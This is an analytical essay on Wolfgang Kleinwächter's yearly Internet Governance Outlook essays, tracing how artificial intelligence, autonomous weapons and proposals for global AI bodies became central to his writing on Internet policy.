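# Wolfgang Kleinwächter's annual Internet Governance Outlook essays and their forecasts about AI

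## What are the Internet Governance Outlooks, and how does Kleinwächter write them?

The Internet Governance Outlooks are essays by Wolfgang Kleinwächter, professor emeritus of Internet policy and regulation at Aarhus University in Denmark. Around the start of every year since 2013, he has described which governments, companies and organisations will meet in the coming year to argue about rules for the Internet, where they disagree, and how he expects the arguments to go. He did not mention artificial intelligence in the first essay, but by 2026 it had its own chapter.

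Kleinwächter has held positions in many of the bodies he writes about. He sat on the UN Working Group on Internet Governance, as he recalls in *Digital Governance Discussion Group (DGDG)* (2024). That group grew out of a UN summit in 2003, wrote a definition of Internet governance and proposed the yearly forum where much of the later debate took place. From 2013 to 2015 he was on the board of ICANN, the corporation that coordinates domain names, so he wrote two of the Outlooks while on the board of an organisation he was assessing. He also spent five years on ICANN's Nominating Committee, one of them as chair, according to his CircleID author page. He was special ambassador of the NetMundial Initiative (2014 to 2016), a platform for cooperation between governments, companies and civil society, and a member of the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, an expert group that proposed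 norms for how states behave online. In November 2012, a few weeks before the first Outlook, a commission of the German parliament heard him as an expert on Internet governance, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Protokoll der 5. Sitzung* (2012).

The essays appear on CircleID, a website that Ali Farshchian launched in September 2002 for people in the Internet industry to publish on. Advertising, sponsorship and paid company channels fund it. ICANNWiki's *CircleID* describes it as a news and opinion site whose readers and commentators work on Internet policy and infrastructure. Kleinwächter writes for those readers and rarely explains acronyms.

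He published the first essay, *Internet Governance Outlook 2013*, on 3 January 2013. He usually publishes them in January, though the second is dated 31 December 2013. He numbered the 2022 edition as the tenth, which makes *Internet Governance Outlook 2026* the fourteenth.

### The institutions and the quarrel between them

Kleinwächter uses "Internet governance" to cover both the technical running of the network (addresses, names, protocols) and the public policy questions that its use raises (speech, privacy, trade, crime). He often calls the first governance "of" the Internet and the second governance "on" the Internet. This broad meaning comes from the Tunis Agenda, which governments adopted in 2005 at the second half of the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), after the first half in Geneva in 2003. DENIC, the registry for Germany's .de domains, still defines the term similarly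 on its *IG-Radar* information page, as shared principles, rules and procedures on which governments, business and civil society work together, each in its own role. This arrangement is usually called the multistakeholder approach.

The technical side of internet governance depends on shared lists of addresses and domain names, because two computers cannot share one public address without confusion and a domain name has to lead to the same place everywhere. ICANN, a private non-profit corporation founded in 1998, coordinates these lists. Governments have an advisory committee at ICANN but no vote on its board, although Kleinwächter remarked that the board "thinks twice" before it rejects advice on which all the governments agree. At the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, governments vote, but companies and civil society groups do not. A dispute over which of the two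 should handle a question is therefore largely about who gets to decide it.

That dispute is older than the Outlooks. At the Tunis summit, some governments tried and failed to place ICANN under an intergovernmental council. The summit compromised on an undefined process of "enhanced cooperation", which each side interpreted in its own way, and the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), a yearly UN discussion meeting that is open to everyone and makes no decisions. The dispute resurfaced in December 2012 at an ITU conference in Dubai, where the United States and allied governments refused to sign the revised telecommunication rules. Kleinwächter wrote the first Outlook in the weeks that followed. He described two camps. China, Russia, Iran, Saudi Arabia and others put sovereignty over a "national Internet segment" first, while the United States and its allies defended the multistakeholder approach.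 Between them he saw "swing states" such as India, Brazil and Kenya, which rejected censorship but also disliked the US government's special role in ICANN (which ended in October 2016) and the dominance of American companies.

The Global Digital Compact reopened the question. UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed it in 2021 as a general agreement on digital policy, and member states adopted it in September 2024. During the negotiations there was a plan for a separate Digital Cooperation Forum in New York, which could have displaced the IGF. The Compact instead recognised the IGF as the main multistakeholder platform for Internet governance, and the twenty-year review of WSIS made the IGF permanent in December 2025.

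Kleinwächter takes a side in this argument as well as reporting on it. In 2013 he warned that an intergovernmental treaty system would stifle growth and restrict human rights, and in 2026 his advice on ICANN was "Never change a winning team." His view of how intense the conflict is has varied. In the 2023 Outlook he counted the "defusing" of the rivalry between the ITU and ICANN among the previous year's good news. Three years later he reported a Russian proposal to ask all ITU members whether a private corporation should manage these resources, and he wondered whether the ITU's conference in Qatar in November 2026 would bring another attempt at a governmental takeover.

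### How an Outlook is built

The essays took some years to settle into a regular structure. Kleinwächter organized the 2013 essay around seven venues. In *Internet Governance Outlook 2014* he used three scenarios and three "negotiation channels". The 2015 edition had "Four Baskets" in its title, and by baskets he meant groups of related issues. He probably took the term from Cold War diplomacy. Negotiators of the 1975 Helsinki Final Act also sorted their subjects into baskets, and Kleinwächter often presents that agreement as a model for cyberspace.

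Nine of Kleinwächter's fourteen Outlook titles contrast two possible futures. *Internet Governance Outlook 2022*, for example, is subtitled "A Global Digital Compact or a Bifurcated Cyberspace?" The 2018 title contrasts cyberwar with détente, the 2024 title "win-win cooperation" with "zero sum games", and the 2025 title "unbordered spaces" with "bordered places". For 2023 he combined cooperation and confrontation into one word, "coop-frontation".

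After the title, Kleinwächter looks back. He quotes his own opening from 2013, calls the situation a "déjà vu", and contrasts two meetings of the past year. Around 100 governments had joined an American-led Summit for Democracy, while the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a bloc that includes China and Russia, had discussed treaties and tighter control of national Internet segments. In his view, the difference from 2012 was that presidents now handled matters once left to specialised agencies.

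Kleinwächter divides the body of the essay into four baskets on cybersecurity, the digital economy, human rights and technology. Under cybersecurity, he covers three negotiations: a UN working group on how states should behave online, the drafting of a UN treaty against cybercrime, and the long talks about autonomous weapons. The digital economy basket covers taxation, trade, platform regulation and sustainable development. Under technology, he argues that governments should keep addresses and domain names out of geopolitical conflicts. For each negotiation, he usually gives the mandate, the next meeting, and the points of agreement and dispute. AI does not yet have its own basket, and he discusses autonomous weapons under cybersecurity and UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI under human rights.

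The essay then gives a calendar, with Germany chairing the G7, Indonesia chairing the G20, China hosting two other blocs, and the ITU electing a new secretary-general in Bucharest. It closes by calling for a "new multistakeholder diplomacy". Kleinwächter suggests that another global commission would deserve the Nobel Peace Prize if it could design a lasting peace in cyberspace. He was a member of the earlier commission that he offers as the precedent.

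Kleinwächter covers many topics in a few thousand words, and he makes some small mistakes. The 2022 essay, which was online by 13 January of that year, dates the Shanghai group's meeting to September 2022. The 2026 essay dates John Perry Barlow's declaration of the independence of cyberspace to 1998, although the 2023 essay gave the correct year, 1996. The essays have no footnotes, so a reader who needs an exact date or figure should check it elsewhere.

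### Four kinds of sentence about the future

The Outlooks mix four kinds of statements about the coming year, of which only the predictions test Kleinwächter's foresight.

Much of the essay lists scheduled events. For example, he writes of the committee drafting the cybercrime treaty: "The first meeting of the AHC is scheduled for mid-January 2022." These are other people's plans, so he is not really at fault if they slip, and he often flags the risk. He called the committee's hope of delivering a final text in September 2023 ambitious, and the UN General Assembly approved the treaty in December 2024.

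In a forecast, Kleinwächter commits to an outcome that could fail to happen. He wrote of two European Union laws on digital markets and online platforms, "It is expected that both legal instruments will be adopted in 2022," and the EU adopted both that year. He often phrases forecasts impersonally like this or softens them with "probably". His closeness to events helps with some forecasts. At the end of 2013, he thought a conference in São Paulo the following April would probably adopt a declaration of principles and a roadmap, and it adopted both.

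Kleinwächter asks many open questions without making a forecast. On the deadlocked talks about autonomous weapons, he asked, "Will 2022 see a continuation of the filibuster", or would the year bring new hopes? Occasionally he makes a forecast by answering his own question, as in "Will the AI bubble burst in 2026? Probably."

Wishes are statements of what Kleinwächter wants governments and others to do, such as "Cybersecurity in the 2020s needs new thinking." It would be wrong to judge this as a prediction, whether or not new thinking arrived.

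For 2014, Kleinwächter described three scenarios: a worst case of national firewalls and state-issued passwords, a best case of more freedom and less surveillance, and a middle course of "stumbling forward", a phrase he borrowed from Bill Clinton. Together they covered nearly anything that could have happened. He did not say which was most likely, so the scenarios describe the stakes but cannot be scored as forecasts.

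### Conference reviews and the DENIC reports

The Outlooks are a small part of what Kleinwächter publishes. During the year he also reviews single meetings for CircleID, such as the IGF in Riyadh in December 2024 and the Munich cybersecurity conference in February 2026. These reviews mostly look back, and he circulates them himself. In January 2025 he sent the Riyadh review to an ICANN mailing list, and Pari Esfandiari (2025), president of the Global TechnoPolitics Forum, replied with her thoughts on tying digital policy to development goals.

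He also writes reports for DENIC, the .de registry. DENIC's author page for Kleinwächter lists monthly and quarterly reports from autumn 2024, and a later version of the page lists reports through spring 2026. The monthly reports take three to six minutes to read, and the quarterly ones take more than twenty. A report on October 2026 on DENIC's *Policy* page, published on 17 November, covers topics including autonomous weapons and the American government's new "Super Intelligence Force".

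The quarterly reports are the better source for checking facts because they have numbered references, but the figures still need care. DENIC's *Q4/2023* gives the 2023 IGF in Kyoto over 12,000 registered participants, while Kleinwächter's review on CircleID gives more than 9,000. *Q4/2023* also contains the clearest justification for discussing AI as part of Internet governance. It argues that the broad Tunis definition already covers the problems new technologies raise, and that narrowing the term to its technical core would only split the debate.

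### What readers made of them

Two days after the 2013 essay appeared, Ali Hussein was discussing it on a Kenyan mailing list, where he found its description of Kenya as a country in the middle especially relevant. In February, Ginger Paque wrote in *Internet Governance* (2013), for the Latin American address registry LACNIC, that many people were now talking of a new cold war, and cited the Outlook in a footnote. Alexander Klimburg also made the comparison in *The Internet Yalta* (2013), where he wrote that the Dubai conference might mark the start of a long Internet cold war.

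*NETmundial*, an article in the journal *Internet Policy Review*, objects that Cold War comparisons served to hide the economic, military and other interests of those who defended the existing order. It criticizes the rhetoric in general, not Kleinwächter in particular. He had already retreated from such comparisons in the 2014 Outlook, when he called it "stupid to build barricades" between the two camps and denied that the split was between East and West. By 2022, however, he was again quoting his old cold war passage with approval.

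The most prominent endorsement came in 2023 from Vint Cerf, who co-designed the Internet's basic protocols and was a leading member of the IGF Leadership Panel. Guterres had appointed this group of eminent people to raise the forum's profile. In a comment under that year's Outlook, Cerf praised its range and said he was sharing it with the panel as "level-setting reading" before it planned its work for the year. This is good evidence that people inside the institutions use the essays for background. It is weaker evidence that the essays are accurate, because that year's essay mentions Cerf and his panel among the good news.

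Klaus Stoll, a former leader of an ICANN constituency and co-founder of the Internet Integrity Task Force, which campaigns for human rights online, wrote two longer replies on CircleID. In "Kleinwaechters Treasure Map" (2023) he accepted the Outlook as a map of the field but disputed an assumption behind the whole debate, that the players ultimately share a commitment to human rights. He saw little or no incentive for them to extend those rights into cyberspace, because large technology companies profit from the present arrangement and will defend their advantage. If he is right, the players have good reasons to ignore Kleinwächter's appeals for cooperation.

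In his second reply, *Would the "Mensch" in the Room Please Stand Up!* (2024), Stoll complains about rumours and fake news that, he says, people were using to manipulate decisions in Internet governance bodies. He does not dispute the Outlook, and he presents Kleinwächter's yearly essay as the opposite kind of communication: "we trust what we read because we know him". Neither Cerf nor Stoll checked how an earlier edition's forecasts had turned out.

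## How did AI move from scattered remarks to a main subject?

Kleinwächter called AI a priority in 2019 and 2020, ranked it lower for three years, and then spent about a third of his January 2024 Outlook on it. He has written about autonomous weapons more consistently, in every edition since 2018, usually under cybersecurity.

| Outlook | Place of AI | Place of autonomous weapons | What he ranks first | Share of text under an AI heading |
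|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Absent | Absent | No single issue | None |
| 2017 | One sentence under technology | A remark on "driverless tanks" | Cybersecurity | None |
| 2018 | Brief remarks, mostly under digital economy | Cybersecurity | Cyberwar or détente, in the title | No AI basket |
| 2019 | One paragraph on emerging technologies | Cybersecurity | No single issue | None |
| 2020 | Two paragraphs under technology | Cybersecurity | No single issue | None |
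| 2021 | Three paragraphs under technology | Cybersecurity | No single issue | None |
| 2022 | Two paragraphs under human rights | Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity | None |
| 2023 | Passing mentions | With the war in Ukraine | Cybersecurity | None |
| 2024 | Own section, third in order | Inside the AI section | Global Digital Compact | About a third |
| 2025 | Own section, third in order | Inside the AI section | AI | About a fifth |
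| 2026 | Own basket, fourth of five | Cybersecurity | No single issue | Just over a fifth |

The last column compares the approximate number of words under a heading that names AI with the approximate total for the essay, excluding readers' comments and advertisements. "None" means that no heading names AI, though the essay may discuss it under other headings.

### An early peak, 2016 to 2020

The early Outlooks focused on other subjects. *Internet Governance Outlook 2015* named the transfer of the "IANA functions", which would end the US government's special role in ICANN, as the key issue in the technical part of Internet governance. The transfer was still under way when Kleinwächter wrote *Internet Governance Outlook 2016*, which named three "main battlefields" (cybersecurity, the "cybereconomy" and human rights) and did not mention AI or autonomous weapons. The new technology that interested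 him was the Internet of Things (everyday objects with a network connection), because the ITU had just set up a group to study it.

Three months after the transfer, Kleinwächter wrote in *Internet Governance Outlook 2017* that there was no "big thing" in the pipeline. He sorted the issues into four baskets. In the last, technology, he gave AI one sentence, placing it "at the center of the discussion" together with cloud computing and the Internet of Things. Near the end, he illustrated why no basket could be discussed alone by remarking that the technology behind driverless cars could also move "driverless tanks", which would turn an economic question into a security question. He did not mention the diplomatic talks on such weapons.

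He dropped the technology basket a year later, leaving three in *Internet Governance Outlook 2018*, where AI comes up here and there. Europe hoped to use it to catch up with American and Chinese platforms, the G7 had proposed a "multistakeholder dialogue" on it, and nobody knew how many jobs robots and algorithms would replace. Lethal autonomous weapons now appear by name, under cybersecurity. Kleinwächter thought a hidden arms race in them was probable and expected discussions about a moratorium. He took Elon Musk's proposal to ban killer robots and Microsoft's idea of a "Digital Geneva Convention" as signs that companies did not want governments to pull them into a cyberwar.

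*Internet Governance Outlook 2019* places AI "number one on the priority list", but the list covers only emerging technologies and the passage is about 110 words long. Kleinwächter gave diplomatic reasons for the ranking, citing a G7 conference on AI in Montreal in December 2018 and President Macron's announcement that AI would be a key issue of France's G7 presidency. In a separate paragraph, he asked whether the UN expert group on autonomous weapons would choose a treaty, a moratorium or a "carte blanche" for their development.

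AI reached its highest rank before the chatbot era in *Internet Governance Outlook 2020*, where Kleinwächter called it "a global topic of the highest priority". The evidence he offered was a list of what official bodies had done in 2019:

- In April an EU expert group presented ethics guidelines.
- In May the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted a recommendation on AI, and the G20 supported it in June.
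- In November UNESCO decided to start work on an ethics instrument.

He suggested the International Space Station as a model for cooperation on AI, but admitted that space was becoming a place of confrontation again. The essay also gives best and worst cases for the coming decade. Two of the worst cases involve AI. One is a cyberwar with AI-based weapons, and the other is an AI "which goes out of human control", though he did not explain how that might happen.

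### Three quieter years, 2021 to 2023

*Internet Governance Outlook 2021* kept AI under technology and gave it about 200 words. Kleinwächter first argued that code contains the biases and priorities of the people who write it, and that this is especially true of algorithms and AI. He then again reviewed what organisations were doing. The UN's intellectual property agency was discussing AI and ownership, the International Labour Organisation was discussing AI and work, and the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, was studying whether AI could be regulated in general. He put autonomous weapons in the cybersecurity basket, where he called the armed drones of the 2020 war in the Caucasus a serious reminder of what future conflicts could look like.

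In the 2022 Outlook, Kleinwächter moved his discussion of AI to human rights. UNESCO had adopted its recommendation on AI ethics two months earlier, and most of the passage describes that document, including its ban on using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. The passage was his longest on AI so far, at over 300 words, but he still ranked cybersecurity as "THE top priority". The weapons passage is almost as long and more argumentative. Inspectors can count tanks and missiles, he wrote, "but how do you count bits and bytes?" He returned to weapons in his conclusion, citing Fritz Haber, the German chemist who hoped in 1914 that poison gas would end the war quickly.

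OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Kleinwächter published the 2023 Outlook six weeks later, on 11 January, without mentioning it and without a section on AI. He had time to mention it, because the essay covers a UN resolution of 20 December and a White House adviser's departure in January. The technologies that worried him were spyware on smartphones, the metaverse and implanted chips. AI appears mainly in lists of planned or existing rules, such as the EU's draft law, the American "AI Bill of Rights" and a Council of Europe convention. Cybersecurity was still "the number one issue" for digital diplomacy.

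The longest passage on AI in that essay is about the war in Ukraine. Kleinwächter argued that autonomous weapons need data, and that data from real fighting are worth more than data from peacetime exercises, so a longer war would produce better weapons. He understood why training data matter, but he applied the point to drones rather than chatbots.

The omission looks strange in hindsight, but Kleinwächter follows negotiations, and in January 2023 diplomats had barely begun to discuss chatbots. He did not name ChatGPT or OpenAI in the 2024, 2025 or 2026 Outlooks either. He reports that many governments decided in 2023 that AI needed rules, but does not say which products had alarmed them.

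### The turn

The change appears in Kleinwächter's conference reviews before it appears in the Outlooks. His review of the 18th IGF, held in Kyoto in October 2023, listed results including 89 "messages" and four reports from the forum's policy networks, which work between the yearly meetings. He named the network on AI first, according to the opening lines on his CircleID author page. In December the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons, and he reviewed it together with three resolutions on other security matters. He titled that review "UN and Cybersecurity", so he still classed autonomous weapons under cybersecurity, as he had since 2018.

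A few weeks later they were under AI. The 2024 Outlook has a section on AI directly after those on the Global Digital Compact and the WSIS review. It runs to about 1,700 words, roughly five times the 2022 passage, and it is the longest section in the essay. Kleinwächter opened it with a list: the G20's principles, the G7's "Hiroshima process" for common AI rules, President Biden's executive order, the EU's law, the Council of Europe's convention, UNESCO's recommendation, a UN expert group, many national strategies, and the weapons talks. (He dated the G20 principles to 2021. They are from 2019, as he wrote correctly in 2020 and 2026.)

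He then asked whether all this was hype, and compared it with the excitement about the Internet in the 1990s. He recalled that many people then thought nothing was broken, so nothing needed fixing. He now saw broad agreement that AI needed some regulation, though "nobody knows how to do it". The rest of the civilian part covers the Bletchley summit, the differences between American and European rules, and proposals for a global AI body, about which he made a suggestion.

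The last third of the section covers military topics: drones in Ukraine, the Israeli army's use of facial recognition in Gaza, and the General Assembly resolution, which Kleinwächter said "contains little substance" despite its 164 votes in favour. It ends with Henry Kissinger's appeal for talks between the United States and China modelled on Cold War nuclear arms negotiations. Kleinwächter still expected the Global Digital Compact, rather than AI, to be "at the center of the discussion" that year, and he listed AI among the subjects on which the Compact's negotiators disagreed most deeply.

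AI took first place in his ranking a year later. His December 2024 review of the IGF in Riyadh put AI first in its title, "AI, WSIS+20 and the Global South". The next month, in the 2025 Outlook, he wrote that AI "will be the top issue in 2025" and gave it a separate calendar with eight entries, from the Paris AI summit in February to the General Assembly in September, with the G7, the ITU and a commission on military AI in between.

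Although Kleinwächter saw AI as the top issue in world politics, that essay places its AI section third, after the WSIS review and the IGF, which together take up nearly twice as much space. The WSIS review was the year's main negotiation in his own field, and he expected it to keep the Internet governance community busy until December. Much of the AI section is again about security. He described UN resolutions on autonomous weapons and military AI, and then a Security Council debate of 19 December 2024, where the invited experts included the AI researchers Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun.

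The 2026 Outlook no longer confines AI to one heading. AI's own basket covers the US-China rivalry, the new UN bodies for AI, and the summits of the G20, the G7 and the Bletchley process. AI weapons are again covered under cybersecurity, alongside UN resolutions on AI in the military and in nuclear command systems. Under digital economy, Kleinwächter discusses a possible AI bubble. Under human rights, he worries about predictive policing and about devices that record brain activity, which AI could help interpret.

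The way Kleinwächter sorts topics also affects the numbers in the table. The AI section's share of the text falls after 2024, from about a third to just over a fifth, mostly because he moved the discussion of weapons out of that section. Without its military part, the 2024 section would have made up about a quarter of the essay, close to the share in 2026. If the passages on weapons and military AI are added to the 2026 section, its share rises to about 30 percent.

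### From four baskets to five

The 2026 essay keeps three of the four baskets used in 2021 and 2022. It replaces the fourth, technology, with one basket for AI and another for "critical Internet resources", mainly the names and addresses that ICANN coordinates.

Technology had always been the least settled of the four. It covered new inventions in 2017, then AI and a possible "standardization war" over technical protocols in 2021. By 2022 AI had moved to human rights, and technology was mostly about Internet resources and the relation between programmers and lawmakers. Kleinwächter had little reason to worry about those resources in this period. He wrote in 2021 that ICANN was no longer a target in geopolitical conflicts, and he reported more good news about ICANN in 2023.

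He did not explain the new arrangement in 2026, but the essay suggests two reasons for it. AI had become too large a topic to share a basket, and Internet resources had become contested again. The disputes over resources arose partly from Russia's proposals at the ITU and partly from a crisis at AFRINIC, the registry that allocates IP addresses in Africa. The organisation Smart Africa had proposed a new council for African Internet governance, and critics feared governments would use it to take over address allocation.

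The split also fits his 2022 argument that technical and political Internet governance are "two different shoes". A single basket would have hidden how the address system differs from AI. He wants the technical community to keep running the address system much as it does now, whereas AI has no established system to defend, and governments are still arguing over which bodies should deal with it.

### Following the diplomats, or following the weapons?

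The simplest explanation for AI's rise in the essays is that Kleinwächter took it up when governments did. Nearly every passage on AI before 2024 lists official bodies and their documents. He gave AI more prominence in 2019 because of the G7 and moved it to human rights in 2022 because of UNESCO. The large 2024 section followed a year in which the G7, the White House, the EU, the British government and the UN all acted on AI. His omission of ChatGPT also supports this explanation, since he would probably have mentioned it at least once in four opportunities if he had been following the technology itself.

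The main objection to this account is that the 2024 section on AI put a concern Kleinwächter already had, autonomous weapons, under a new heading. He had covered these weapons for six years by then, and in 2022 and 2023 he wrote about them with more feeling than about any other use of AI. He already had views on whether a machine should decide about life and death, and on why a ban would be hard to verify.

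However, the weapons passages also follow the timing of diplomatic talks. Governments held informal meetings on the subject from 2014, but Kleinwächter did not mention them in 2016 or 2017. The formal UN expert group first met in November 2017, and the Outlook published two months later mentions the weapons by name. (He has variously dated the start of the talks to 2013, 2014 and about 2017. Each date has some basis, since governments agreed in 2013 to hold the meetings.) The content of the 2024 section also suggests that it did not grow out of the weapons passages. Two thirds of it concerns civilian rules, and the military part comes at the end. Two years later he could move the weapons back to cybersecurity and still fill a basket on AI.

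Diplomacy therefore better explains when Kleinwächter took up both AI in general and AI weapons. The weapons talks also help to explain his tone. He had watched them go on for years without a treaty before he turned to AI in earnest, and in 2024 he was quick to describe the Bletchley declaration as talk without action.

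## What do the Outlooks argue about governing AI?

Kleinwächter wants governments, companies, civil society and technical experts to govern AI together, as he thinks they should govern the Internet. In 2024 he argued that existing agreements on Internet governance already covered AI. By 2026 he thought AI needed its own definition and far more rules than the Internet had. He worries most about the use of AI in weapons.

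### Does Internet governance already include AI?

In the 2024 Outlook, Kleinwächter complained that terms such as "AI governance", "data governance" and "cyber governance" had created "more confusion than clarity". He saw no need for them, given the broad Tunis definition.

He explained his reasoning more fully in *The role of governments in policy and regulation in the digital sphere*, which he wrote in 2024 for GISWatch, a civil society report series. The Tunis Agenda covers both the "evolution" and the "use" of the Internet, so in his view its principles apply to AI systems, which use the Internet. But AI, unlike addresses and protocols, belongs to the application layer, where countries can take different approaches and each topic needs its own "special governance model". The Tunis definition therefore settles who should take part in governing AI but leaves almost all other questions open.

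AI's use of the Internet is weak grounds for placing it under Internet governance. Developers trained today's chatbots largely on text from the web, but plenty of AI runs without a connection. A drone that picks its own targets, for example, is most useful to an army when the enemy has jammed its radio link. Tech Policy Press' *Internet Governance and Digital Governance* reaches the opposite conclusion from the Outlooks, arguing that a separate term suits technologies such as AI because they use the Internet's infrastructure but are distinct from it.

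Kleinwächter also reads into the definition a requirement for open, transparent and bottom-up processes, but those words are not in it. Elsewhere, the Tunis Agenda calls policy authority over public questions about the Internet "the sovereign right of States", so a government that wanted to decide AI policy alone could cite the same document.

### Rules that nobody knows how to write

According to Kleinwächter, many people thought the early Internet needed no fixing, but nearly everyone thought AI needed rules. In 2024 he described a range of possible rules, from detailed duties and outright bans on uses that violate human dignity to general principles, with the details postponed until people could assess what particular applications did. The EU preferred specific rules for different uses, and the United States preferred a general framework.

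Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, expected other countries to copy the EU's AI law as they had copied its data protection law. Kleinwächter doubted this because the AI law was much more complex and depended on codes of conduct and supervisors that did not yet exist. In the 2026 Outlook he wrote that this "Brussels Effect" would no longer work as it had, because President Trump had threatened to retaliate if the EU punished American technology companies. The consensus of 2024 had not extended to international rules, and Kleinwächter quoted an American official who rejected any "global governance of AI".

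This argument is hard to reconcile with the one about Tunis. The Internet institutions that Kleinwächter admires developed while governments mostly stayed out. If AI needs regulation early on, the history of those institutions is a poor guide to governing it.

### Would an ICANN for AI work?

Kleinwächter nevertheless looked to that history when he discussed proposals for a global AI body, asking in the 2024 Outlook, "Would something like an ICANN make sense for AI?" Guterres had pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Von der Leyen had proposed as a model the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews research for governments and makes no rules. A UN expert group had examined more than twenty models, most of them intergovernmental.

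He did not say what such a body would do, and he did not repeat the suggestion in the next two Outlooks. He liked the precedent because the Internet's founders had invented new non-governmental institutions instead of copying old intergovernmental ones.

ICANN works because nearly everyone gains from using the same list of names. A network operator that switched to a rival list would cut its customers off from part of the Internet, so it has good reason to stay even if nobody forces it to. ICANN can also withhold a place in the root zone, the master list it coordinates, and a company needs that place to run a new domain ending.

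AI developers do not depend on each other in this way. A company can train and sell a powerful model without an entry in any shared list, and it may gain by carrying on if its competitors slow down for safety. The model may also harm people who have no dealings with the company.

*Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on developers to slow down until safety work and independent oversight could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the idea but did not help work out the details. If they mean it, each of them needs a way to check that the others are slowing down too. The IAEA, unlike ICANN, has inspectors who do that kind of work, but AI inspectors would face the question Kleinwächter raised in 2022 of how to count bits and bytes.

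Milton Mueller, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology who has written a book about ICANN, made a similar objection in a June 2024 speech, *The Power to Govern Ourselves*. He said AI has no central root zone and no "Nash equilibrium" (a situation where nobody gains by breaking away alone) on a common name space. He found it "laughable" to imagine everyone involved in AI agreeing on a common institution, especially where national security was at stake.

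Mueller has these doubts even though he admires ICANN. He also recalled how hard it was to build. The United States gave up control of it sixteen years later than planned, even though almost no government had previously had authority over domain names. By contrast, governments already have laws, ministries and armies that deal with AI.

An ICANN-like body might suit narrower tasks where developers benefit from compatibility, such as creating a common way for AI agents to identify themselves online, but it would do little about a company that builds something dangerous.

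### Who would decide?

Mueller objected mainly to the word "multistakeholder". He argued that Internet institutions adopted it during the WSIS negotiations to make an unusual arrangement sound acceptable to governments. Any organisation that consults many people can call itself multistakeholder, so the term obscures the fact that private actors make the decisions at ICANN. Mueller would rather speak openly of governance by non-state actors.

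Alexander Klimburg disagreed in *Internet's Two Bodies*. Mueller answered in *Why We Need to Discard the Word "Multistakeholder"* that participation is meaningless unless participants have real authority or can hold decision-makers to account. Klimburg's second reply, *Multistakerholderism and Its Discontents* (December 2024), argued that the term "multistakeholder" had protected the Internet's private institutions since 2005, and that hostile governments would redefine it if its supporters gave it up. He wrote that those institutions also had to attend talks they disliked, as the Red Cross does whenever humanitarian law comes up. He cited Kleinwächter's view that the multistakeholder approach is more a "methodology" for organising cooperation than a fixed model.

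Klimburg has a good case for keeping the word where private institutions already hold authority. AI has no such institution to protect, so Mueller's question about who decides is harder to avoid. Kleinwächter wants all the groups to work towards compromises, but he does not explain who would decide if they failed to agree, or who could make a company comply. He did recognise part of the problem in the 2025 Outlook, where he complained that consultations with two-minute speaking slots were not enough if the negotiators had no procedure for using what they heard.

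Joanna Kulesza, a law professor at the University of Lodz, argues in *Internet Governance in 2026* that much of the power has already moved elsewhere, as governments increasingly make decisions about the Internet through security alliances, criminal law and cooperation between enforcement agencies. The IGF has little influence on these decisions. The new UN cybercrime treaty directly affects the companies that run Internet infrastructure, and NATO treats undersea cables and cloud systems as matters of defence.

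Kulesza wrote about the Internet, but the 2026 Outlook contains evidence that her argument also applies to AI. Trump's AI plan calls American dominance in the technology "a national security imperative", and Putin wants more AI in military command systems. Kleinwächter quotes Kulesza at the end of the essay and replies that governments and non-state actors will both inevitably play a bigger role, so they should understand each other's responsibilities and share decisions.

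He gives no reason why a defence ministry would want to share them. His best example is a UN meeting on military AI, planned for Geneva in summer 2026, that would be open to all stakeholders, though being able to attend doesn't mean having a vote. Kulesza's advice is more practical. She recommends that technical experts and civil society write guidance officials can use, get involved early when governments start to apply new laws, and talk to security agencies.

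### Summits without commitments

Kleinwächter is critical of the AI summits. In 2024 he quoted the Bletchley declaration's promise of an "internationally inclusive network" for safety research and commented, "This sounds fine but says nothing." He called the event a "Talkshop" and wondered whether its successor in Seoul would duplicate the AI for Good summit, which the ITU has organised since 2017. In 2026 he wrote that the process had stalled after the United States refused to approve the final document in Paris, and he reported "considerable scepticism" that the New Delhi summit would produce more than nice words.

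Kleinwächter's complaint about the Bletchley declaration is fair, since the declaration bound nobody. He made a similar remark about the UN expert group's five principles for governing AI, so he was not simply favouring the UN. But he is much kinder to the IGF, which he presents as a success even though it makes no binding decisions either. One could defend this double standard on the grounds that the heads of government and company chiefs at Bletchley had the power to commit themselves to something, and most people at an IGF do not.

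Kleinwächter also covers the AI summits unevenly. The 2026 Outlook has only one sentence on the network of AI safety institutes agreed in Seoul, although such institutes do the practical testing of advanced models. The Bletchley summit took place in November 2023, but he has variously dated it to October 2023 and February 2023, and has dated the start of the summit process to 2022.

### Weapons and the Potsdam Call

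Kleinwächter wrote in 2024 that an AI arms race was "exploding", and a year later that military uses were moving to the centre of the AI debate. In the 2026 Outlook he also warned that if AI gained a role in nuclear command, the world could fall victim to an AI "hallucination" (a confident false output), and that terrorists or criminals might obtain AI weapons.

Kleinwächter has also campaigned on autonomous weapons. In June 2025 he moderated an IGF session on them, according to Digital Watch's *Open Forum #79 Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). After that meeting, 34 academics from 21 countries drafted the Potsdam Call on Autonomous Weapon Systems, an initiative of members of the Leibniz Society of Sciences, a German learned society. The signatories included Kleinwächter, Kulesza, Vint Cerf and Martin Hellman, a winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science.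 They sent it to Guterres and the president of the General Assembly.

Kleinwächter published the text in *Learning from History* in August 2025, eighty years after the Potsdam Conference and the bombing of Hiroshima. It is modeled on Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein's 1955 manifesto against nuclear war. The signatories accept that autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear ones, allow targeted strikes, but they see the danger in the loss of "meaningful human control". If machines decide to kill, governments may resort to violence more easily and could deploy enough of these weapons to cause enormous destruction.

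The signatories ask world leaders to keep humans in control of life-and-death decisions and to negotiate, as the nuclear powers did in the 1960s and 1970s. The Casimir Pulaski Foundation, a Polish think tank, noted in *The Potsdam Call on Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the signatories do not demand a total ban.

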